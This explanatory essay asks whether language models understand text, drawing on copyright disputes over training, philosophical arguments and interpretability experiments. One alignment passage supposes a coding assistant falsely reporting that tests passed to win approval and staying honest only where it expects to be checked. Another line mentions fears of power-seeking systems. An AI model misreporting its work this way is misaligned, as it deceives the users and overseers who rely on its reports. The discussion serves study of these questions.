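# Whether machine processing of text counts as understanding it, in copyright law and in AI alignment

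## How a language model processes text, and two disputes about whether it understands

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama on enormous quantities of human writing. People in two fields dispute whether a model understands any of that writing. In copyright law, the question comes up when authors and publishers sue over the copying of their works for training. Some defenders of the practice answer that the machine only extracts statistics and does not read. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, researchers describe the same models as representing facts, making plans and sometimes pursuing aims of their own.

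### From a sentence to a prediction

*Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), an essay by Emory University law professor Matthew Sag, uses the unfinished phrase "the girl with the dark" as an example. A language model is a mathematical function, so the text has to become numbers before the model can process it. A program called a tokeniser cuts the phrase into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens available to it, has a fixed number. Common words usually have their own token, so these five words probably become five tokens. Rare words are split into several pieces, which lets a vocabulary of limited size cover any text. At this stage the phrase is a list of numbers that identify the tokens but carry no information about their meaning.

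The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers that works like coordinates in a space of many dimensions. It looks the vector up in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. In most current models, training sets the values in this table from scratch, along with the rest of the model, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians. Words with related meanings tend to end up with vectors near one another.

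A word's vector in the table is the same whatever the sentence, so "dark" starts with the same vector after "the girl with the" and after "the power failed and the house went". A stack of layers then changes the vector at every position in the text, each in two steps. In the first, called attention, the model scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, adds up vectors from those positions, weighted by score, and adds the sum to the current vector. This step can carry information about "girl" to the position of "dark". In the second, a small network projects the vector into a larger space, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down, and the model adds this output to the vector. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting vector a contextualised embedding, which represents the word at one point in one text.

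After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this last component the prediction head. "Hair" might get a high probability, "eyes" a somewhat lower one and "propeller" almost none. The surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the phrase and repeats the process for the next token.

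A model's weights are its stored numbers, both the table of vectors and everything that governs the layers. They stay the same from one text to the next. Its internal activity is the set of vectors it computes for a particular text. A lawyer who asks whether a model contains a book is asking about the weights, while a researcher who says that a model is representing a girl, or a lie, is usually talking about the internal activity.

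### How training sets the weights

The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), explains training through the example of a model with two numbers. A company wants to predict sales from its advertising budget and starts with a poor guess, that sales equal 2 times the budget plus 5,000. It compares the predictions with past figures, adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, and arrives at something like 50 times the budget plus 7,500. A language model has billions of such numbers, and no one can solve for the best values directly, so training adjusts them a little at a time.

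The weights begin as random numbers, so an untrained model, in Sag's example, is as likely to follow "the girl with the dark" with "watermelon" or "harmonica" as with "hair". At each position in the training text, the correct next token is the one the author wrote. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If a model treats all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary as about equally likely, it gives the correct one a probability of about 1 in 50,000, for an error of 10.8. If training raises the probability to one half, the error falls to 0.7. After each batch of passages, the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

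Different passages change a model's weights in different ways. The Copyright Office quotes a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" and one from a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights sadder". Training on Austen's sentence makes "people" more likely after "there are few", and training on Snicket's makes "sights" more likely. After a very large number of such adjustments, the weights reflect what many texts have in common, which is why Sag says that no single source explains why a model gives "hair" a higher probability.

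This general tendency has exceptions. Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues, whose work the Copyright Office cites, tested Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 per cent and each later word more than 90 per cent. General patterns of English don't make "furiously" a likely word after "Colorless green ideas sleep". The model had learned that particular sentence, an effect researchers call memorisation.

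### Which steps copy the text

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, so it matters where in this process anyone makes a copy. Developers plainly make copies when they assemble the dataset, because they download books, articles and web pages, move the files between storage systems, convert them to other formats and save filtered versions. The Copyright Office finds that these steps clearly implicate the reproduction right, and Sag agrees about the locally stored files. Sag adds that the tokenised version is technically also a copy, since the numbers can be turned back into the original text.

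Sag and the Copyright Office disagree about whether the training run itself makes copies. Under the Copyright Act, something counts as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration", and during training the passages pass through the computer's memory in batches. Sag considers these snippets too short-lived to count. The Copyright Office thinks they may last long enough, depending on the hardware and software, and notes that developers first have to copy the dataset onto faster storage anyway. Earlier cases give some support to each side. One appeals court found no copy where a buffer held each piece of a television programme for 1.2 seconds, while another found one where software stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to diagnose faults.

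OpenAI and Google told the Copyright Office that a trained model holds no copy of its training data. The Office replied that this depends on whether the model has memorised protected work. If a model can reproduce a passage that nobody supplied in the prompt, the passage must exist in the weights in some form, and copying those weights may infringe, whereas copying the weights of a model that has kept no substantial part of the work does not. Meta cited a study that put one model's memorisation rate at around one per cent, and the Office responded that one per cent of a dataset of this size may not be trivial.

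On every account, then, at least one step copies whole works, and that step ends before the model processes any text. Whether the machine later understands the text doesn't change the fact that the works were copied, and could matter only to whether the law excuses the copying.

### Expression, ideas and fair use

Copyright protects an author's expression, meaning the particular choice and arrangement of words, but leaves ideas and facts free for anyone to use. If *Pride and Prejudice* were still in copyright, another novelist could write about a woman who misjudges a proud suitor, and a historian could learn from it what an entailed estate meant for a family of daughters, but neither could reprint Austen's chapters. Protection also covers substantially similar versions and some characters, such as Snoopy, so the line between expression and ideas can be hard to find, as it is in training.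 Meta told the Copyright Office that training identifies patterns of language across a broad body of text and does not extract protected expression. The Association of American Publishers replied that expression, the words an author used and their order, is the only thing training extracts. Next-token prediction gives both sides some support, because the target at every step is the author's next word, but the weights mostly retain patterns that many authors share.

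Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement in the US, and the party that did the copying has to prove it. Courts weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains. The first is the purpose and character of the use. This factor favours nonprofit and educational uses over commercial ones, and it also favours transformative uses, whose purpose or character differs from that of the original. The second is the nature of the work, since copying from a technical article is easier to justify than copying from a novel or a song. The third is how much of the work was used. Copying a small part usually favours the defence, though some courts have accepted the copying of entire works and others have refused a short extract because it was the "heart" of the work. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original, including the effect if the same use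 became widespread. Courts have no formula for combining the factors and decide each case on its facts.

None of the fair use factors is whether the user understood the work, but understanding can bear on the purpose of the use. Sag argues in *Non-Expressive Use* that copying should generally not infringe if it does not communicate a work's expression to a human reader. That principle seems to suit AI training if the model is seen as a counter of patterns. It is unclear how far US courts will accept it for generative models. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, an article for a rightsholders' group, reports that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, on 29 September 2026. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according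 to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Alignment, and why researchers ask about intent

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Training a model to predict text well does not by itself solve this problem. A model fresh from next-token training may answer a question with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, and the Copyright Office describes one goal of this later training as outputs that "align" with human preferences or intent. It is hard to tell whether the extra training has given the model the aims its developers intended or only behaviour that looks right in the situations they checked. This uncertainty matters more as systems become more capable and act with less supervision. Sag's copyright essay mentions the fear that future systems might seek power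 and pursue misaligned objectives, to the point of human extinction.

Alignment researchers worry about the model's own intent. Intent here means choosing an action because one represents it as bringing about a particular outcome. Suppose a model working as a programming assistant falsely reports that its code passed every test. It may have misread the log, or it may have produced the report because it represented a clean report as the way to get the user's approval. The report would read the same in both cases, but a clearer log would fix only the misreading. A model seeking approval might keep reporting falsely wherever it expected no one to check, and report accurately everywhere else. Since the output alone may not show which explanation is right, some researchers turn to interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation.

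### Two statements that seem to conflict

Sag writes that a model learns from many texts to predict "hair" after "the girl with the dark", but that it "does not understand grammar or society". It updates probabilities to match statistical patterns in the training data, which reflect grammatical rules and social norms. Sag (2023) had put it more strongly in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, saying that the GPT models have "no internal mental state, no thoughts, and no feelings" that they are trying to express. However, that sentence is in a footnote about authorship, and Sag's argument that training is fair use comes later in the testimony.

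Alignment researchers make claims such as that a model knew it was being tested or intended to mislead its user. A milder claim of this kind has already entered the copyright debate. When the Copyright Office rejected the argument that training is inherently non-expressive, it cited *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues identified internal mechanisms that they associate with writing poetry, including some that plan rhymes. Planning a rhyme means choosing earlier words for the sake of a later one, which at least resembles an intention. Beckmann and Queloz go further in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), arguing that findings about models' internal mechanisms make the picture of mere imitation "increasingly untenable", but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

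OpenAI has used both vocabularies in its comments to the Copyright Office. It called model weights "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. It also described pre-training, the main phase of next-token training, as the step that teaches a model "the broad foundations of language, grammar, and reasoning". Both descriptions could be true, since one concerns what the weights consist of and the other what a model can do with them. But a reader who saw only the first would be unlikely to guess the second, and the second is hard to reconcile with the statement that a model does not understand grammar, unless understanding grammar means more than being able to use it.

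This leaves two questions. The first is whether the legal argument that training conveys no author's expression to a new audience depends on Sag's denial of understanding. The second is which sense of understanding a claim about intent requires. A thermostat turns on the heating without intending anything, whereas a person who lies must have some grasp of what the listener will come to believe. We cannot say where a language model falls between these two until we define "understand".

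## Four senses of understanding a text

The verb "understand" has at least four senses. Functional understanding is the ability to use a text correctly across varied tasks, such as summarising it, answering questions about it and following its instructions. Representational understanding is having internal states that track what a text is about (semantic representations) and organising and using them in the right way. Referential understanding is a connection between words and the things in the world they stand for. Experiential understanding is a conscious grasp or enjoyment of what a text says. Fluent adults usually have all four, so people rarely distinguish them in ordinary speech. Philosophers who argue about machine understanding rely on cases, mostly imaginary, in which one is present and another is missing.

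### Functional understanding

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing expected the objection that a machine might produce sentences without understanding them, and answered it with an imaginary oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that even a sceptic would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

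The argument for the functional sense is that people already apply it to one another. A teacher can't look inside a pupil's head, so she asks for a summary and then asks a question that the text doesn't answer directly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett generalised this practice into what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and assuming that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program can't predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, then the system has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does. A thermostat barely qualifies, because attributing beliefs to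 it predicts nothing beyond what a description of its switch already predicts.

In this sense, Sag's statement that a language model does not understand grammar is false, since current models almost always use grammar correctly. Some have also passed versions of Turing's test. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

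But passing depends partly on the judge. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), recalls a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it returned a question about what else came to mind about their father. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers a better definition that doesn't depend on a judge, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, has "the intelligence of a toaster".

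The machine is a lookup table. A large team of programmers lists every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would reply. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user types again, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. A programmer thought of every clever remark it prints. Block compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves to the other. The machine is built to have functional understanding, but it has no representational understanding, because nothing in it stands for, say, a father across the different conversations that mention one.

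One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's talk. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Requiring an intelligent system to avoid such an explosion of possibilities would add a condition on its internal processing, and Block wanted to show that the definition needs one. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues instead that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. If so, a behavioural definition might survive.

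Block seems right about the definition, but no real computer can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a system that copes with a wide range of unfamiliar texts must be working out its answers in some other way. Correct use is therefore good evidence of something more than lookup. This evidence is weakest where the text, or the standard answers to questions about it, appeared in the training data, because a model that has memorised those answers is to that extent working like Block's machine.

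### Representational understanding

Block thought his machine lacked a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted that he could not say much about what that richness was. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Beckmann and Queloz, is one attempt to say more. They start from an idea widely supported among philosophers of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding in a language model, each requiring a different kind of connection.

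Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, means connecting the different ways the same thing can appear. A model has it when a single internal state, which interpretability researchers call a feature, responds to all of them. The phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the bridge's name in another language should all activate the same feature. The feature must also be specific, since one that responded as strongly to every bridge would represent bridges in general. Mastering a concept also involves connecting it with others that help define it, as "bachelor" connects with "man" and "unmarried".

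State-of-the-world understanding adds facts that could have been otherwise. A model with this understanding completes "Marie Curie was a" with "physicist" because it has linked its feature for Curie to its feature for physicists, not only because those words often occur together. Training can store such a link in the weights, but a model may also need to update its picture of a situation as it processes a text. Beckmann and Queloz call this dynamic understanding. If a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a coat pocket, a model with dynamic understanding changes its internal record of where the key is.

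Principled understanding requires the model to replace separate facts with a procedure that generates them. An example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 because the total of 126 wraps around. A network could memorise all 12,769 such sums, but one small network learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. This procedure also gives the right answer for sums that never appeared in training.

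Beckmann and Queloz distinguish using a principle learned in training from discovering a new one afterwards, and report that language models typically had more difficulty with the second. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Scores have since risen sharply, but they are functional evidence and don't show whether the model found one rule or combined many shortcuts.

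The main argument for the representational sense is that it explains why correct use extends to new cases. Two pupils may both get full marks on a set of long division exercises, one because she has worked out how the method works and the other because he has memorised the answers. Only the first can divide numbers she has never seen, so how the pupils produce their answers is a better guide to their later performance than their marks.

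An observer can find more information in a system than the system uses. Someone with the right software could locate jet streams in a climate simulation's numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Likewise, a successful probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal activity, might detect information that the model doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz respond with a stricter standard. A state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour concerning that thing and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Researchers can test this by causal intervention, changing the state to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

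Passing this check does not settle what an internal state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state itself, from its content, which is what the state represents. A state that responds to cats might represent cats, cat-shaped things, or only the word "cat" and the words that tend to appear near it. One way to determine the content is to look at the state's function. Beckmann and Queloz report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière treat training as a form of selection, which gives internal states functions much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. On this view, if training preserved a state because it tracked cats, tracking cats is its function, and a model that activates it for a dog has made a mistake.

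A model can have the right representations and still not use them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general procedures. In research they cite on syllogisms, one mechanism in a model handled logical form correctly, but it was outweighed by others that responded to how plausible the statements were. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. It had some representational understanding of validity without the functional understanding that usually goes with it, which is the reverse of Block's machine. It may therefore be more useful to ask which mechanism handled a particular task than whether the model as a whole understands.

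### Referential understanding

A system might organise its internal states perfectly and still have no link to anything outside itself. Stevan Harnad illustrated this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. An English speaker might learn Chinese from it with great effort, as codebreakers decipher ancient scripts, because she already has a language and knows about the world. Someone trying to learn Chinese from it as a first language would only ever pass from one meaningless symbol to another. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of words to the ability to pick out things with the senses, then defining other words in terms of these. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

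Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the remaining islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how it works when built, the octopus can offer only vague praise because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say.

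Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. The story now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour. Current models give detailed advice about situations that no training text exactly describes, perhaps because they learn from far more text than two islanders could exchange. But the claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction. Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on a vast collection of Java programs but never on the results of running them. It might write plausible code without any information about what the code does. They allow that adding such information could supply what is missing. Developers now commonly train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as on text.

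Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill object in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, its place in a network of other concepts. People use "justice" and "unicorn" meaningfully without being able to point at either. On this account, a dictionary's circle of definitions contains much of what there is to know about meaning, provided that the learner's internal states reproduce its structure. The paper defends representational understanding well but, as its title indicates, does not show that a model's words refer to anything.

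In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the view that a language model's words can refer to real things. They draw on a tradition in the philosophy of language which holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which the word had the right history. A line that ants happen to trace in the sand has no such history, so it refers to nothing even if it looks like writing. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that because a language model's training text consists of words people used to talk about real things, this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

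If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus's "coconut" probably refers to coconuts too, which shows that reference requires little. Referring to coconuts would not help the octopus recognise one or build a catapult. The link they describe is historical, and a speaker can have it without the ability to pick things out that Harnad wanted. Their conclusion also has a gap. In Saul Kripke's version of the theory, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and it is not obvious that a language model can intend anything.

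In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière apply the theory of function described above to language models. If human raters reward a model for accurate answers, training may preserve some of its internal states because they correspond to how things are in the world, and not only because they help to predict words. Mollo and Millière argue that such states refer, and that a model can have them without a camera or a robot body. This standard is stricter than requiring a word to have the right history, but it doesn't require the ability to recognise things, as Harnad does. However, it makes reference depend on what training selected for, which is hard to establish for any particular state.

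Another of Putnam's examples separates reference from internal organisation and experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his brain in a vat, whose only contact with the world is through a computer that feeds it a virtual one. The brain could have the same internal organisation and experiences as an ordinary English speaker, but Putnam argued that its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats, because it has never had the right kind of connection with either.

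### Experiential understanding

John Searle thought computers lacked something that neither better programs nor cameras could supply. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he was responding to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail.

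Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and identify them only by shape. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English in the normal way. To someone outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

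1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first premise states what Searle means by "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Searle believed that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, and denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which rests on what seems obvious to the man in the room. It would apply to a language model as well as to the programs of 1980, since a person with enough time and paper could do all of the model's multiplications by hand.

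Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man understands no Chinese, but say that he is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scrap paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still have no idea that the stories were about hamburgers. If he doesn't understand, Searle says, the system can't either, because it is only a part of him.

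That last step is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's counterexample that parts of our brains may solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although we can't solve them ourselves. David Cole makes a related point. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will not describe Searle, and his beliefs and memories have no influence on them. If the program creates any understanding, it would belong to someone other than Searle, so his report that he understands nothing does not settle whether there is any understanding. Searle objects that the only evidence for a second mind is the good answers, and that whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right about that, but his own evidence comes from only one part of the system, so neither side has the stronger case.

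The robot reply connects this debate with reference. Its defenders agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose to put it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols. He would control the robot's arms without knowing it and still know nothing about hamburgers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong sort of causal link between a computer and the world, but that this doesn't show every link would fail. Fodor's reply seems sound on whether the robot's words refer, but it doesn't show that the robot experiences understanding them.

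Searle later gave a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely formal, because they operate on symbols by their shape. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things. Form is not the same as content and is not enough to produce it, so programs alone are not enough for minds. The Chinese Room is meant to support the third premise. Critics, including David Chalmers, attack the step from a program to a computer running one. A recipe is also purely formal, and no recipe is crumbly, but someone who follows it can make a crumbly cake. Searle instead compared running a program to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which doesn't leave anyone wet. Which comparison fits depends on the kind of understanding in question. A computer that simulates writing a summary produces a real summary, so the rainstorm comparison doesn't fit functional understanding. It may fit the enjoyment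 of a poem, since a simulation of that might involve no enjoyment.

In 1980 Searle stated his conclusion in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something, and by 2010 he also stated it in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift. His case is still most persuasive when it is about experience. Everyone knows the difference between hearing a familiar language and an unknown one, and it seems to be a difference in what listening is like as well as in what one can do afterwards.

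The main difficulty with making understanding depend on experience is that nobody could detect such understanding. Philosophers discuss imaginary "zombies", creatures that behave exactly like people but have no consciousness. A zombie could discuss a novel, have all the right internal representations and refer to everything its neighbours refer to, so it would understand the novel in the other three senses. On an experiential definition it would understand nothing, and no conversation would reveal this. Evolution could not have favoured real understanders over zombies either, since predators and mates could not have told them apart. Searle replies to a similar objection that how we know other people have mental states is a separate question from what we attribute to them when we say they do. This is a fair point about meaning, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a particular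 machine has experiential understanding.

### One poem in four senses

Suppose a language model receives William Wordsworth's "I Wandered Lonely as a Cloud" and replies that a solitary walker comes upon a mass of daffodils beside a lake and later takes pleasure in remembering them. The summary is correct, but the model has never seen anything the poem describes, and it may feel nothing.

In the functional sense, the model has made a good start. A teacher would next ask what "wealth" the daffodils brought the speaker, to see whether the model would explain the word as a store of happy memories and not as money. But the poem is a poor test, because thousands of study guides explain it and the model may have memorised their answers. A new poem about a different remembered scene would be a better test.

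To judge whether the model has representational understanding, we would need to know how it produced the summary. In the last stanza, the speaker is lying on his couch and the flowers are only in his mind. Researchers could look for an internal state that tracks whether the daffodils are present or remembered, and then change it from "remembered" to "present". If the model then wrote that the speaker went back to the lake, it was probably using that state to write the summary. If the summary stayed the same, the model may have relied on some other state or on a memorised study guide.

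Whether "daffodils" in the summary refers to daffodils depends on the theory. Dorothy Wordsworth and her brother saw the flowers at Ullswater in April 1802, and she described them in her journal. A chain of human use runs from flowers like those, through the poem and its copies, to the model's training data. That chain may be enough for reference on Mandelkern and Linzen's account. Harnad would say that the model lacks the ability that gives such words their meaning. A reader who has never seen a daffodil can build on other yellow flowers she has seen, but a model trained only on text has no such starting point.

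The poem is about a feeling, and a reader who shares some of it understands the poem in a way that a summary can't convey. Wordsworth uses the word "pleasure", so the model's mention of it isn't evidence that the model felt any, though this doesn't show that it felt nothing.

One person may therefore say that this model understands the poem, meaning that it can summarise and interpret it, while another says that it doesn't, meaning that it takes no pleasure in daffodils. These two may agree on every fact about the model. They really disagree only if they are using "understand" in the same sense, and then they can at least say what evidence would help to settle the question.

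| Sense | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Evidence that settles little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Correct summaries, answers and applications across varied tasks on unfamiliar texts | Failure when someone rewords the question or changes the task | Good answers about a text whose standard interpretations were in the training data |
| Representational | One internal state responds to different descriptions of the same thing, and changing it alters the output as predicted | Researchers trace the answer to a memorised passage or a shortcut | A probe that succeeds, with no causal intervention to follow it up |
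| Referential | A history of use linking the word to the thing, a state that training preserved because it tracked the thing, or an ability to recognise the thing, depending on the theory | The absence of whichever link the theory requires | Fluent definitions of a word in terms of other words |
| Experiential | A well-supported theory of which processes produce consciousness, and the discovery of those processes in the system | The same theory, and the discovery that the system lacks those processes | The system's own statements about what it feels, which it could have learned from human writing |

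## What experiments inside language models show about meaning

Evidence for semantic representations inside a model varies widely in strength. Decoding a property with a probe is the weakest, since the model may not use the information the probe finds. Causal intervention is stronger because it tests whether changing an internal state affects the output, but a state that passes this test in a single task might only control one answer. The strongest evidence is consistent use, where a single change to one state alters the model's answers about France's capital, currency and continent, each in the right direction.

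Decoding has a further weakness, because the probe is itself trained and may have learned what the researcher credits to the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving every word an arbitrary label and training probes to recover it from the internal activity of the language model ELMo. A probe built as a small neural network recovered the arbitrary labels more than 90 per cent of the time, almost as often as it recovered real parts of speech. ELMo could not have learned labels that Hewitt and Liang had made up, so the probe must have memorised them. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted values, did about as well on parts of speech but much worse on the arbitrary labels, so success with a simple probe is better evidence that the information came from the model.

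### A board that no text described

The best-known experiment to combine decoding with intervention used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), wrote out 20 million randomly generated games as lists of squares and trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next square. The model received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation could not explain this, because a new model trained without any games that began with a particular one of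 the four possible opening moves made illegal predictions in such games only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to detect whether it held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. A probe made from a small neural network was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained model with random weights. To test whether the trained model used this information, the researchers took positions from the middle of games and adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, which can't have appeared in the training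 data.

The evidence was still open to doubt because a simple probe had failed, with an error rate of about 20 per cent, and the neural network probe might have been computing much of the board position itself. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained the failure in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so a disc's label changes at every turn. With these labels a simple probe was more than 99 per cent accurate in the later layers, and adding a vector to the model's activity was enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board. A probe can therefore fail just because the researcher has looked for the wrong categories.

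*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined how the model computes the state of the board and found no general procedure for flipping lines of discs. The model seems to combine many narrow rules, each covering one pattern, such as a move on a particular square when certain neighbouring squares are occupied. In the terms of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, it has state-of-the-world understanding of the game but little principled understanding. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because a list of moves fixes exactly one position, while a sentence about a marriage or a war leaves most of the situation open.

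### From Dallas to Austin

Some interventions on language models support a hypothesis more strongly than others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes how researchers held a feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but almost any feature connected with the bridge might have had the same effect at that strength. An intervention is more convincing if the hypothesis predicts a specific answer that would otherwise be unlikely.

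Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They asked it to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct answer, Austin, can be worked out from two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But a model trained on similar sentences could produce the answer without using either fact.

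Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. It imitates the original using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers could label each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, and they then traced which features had contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step inference.

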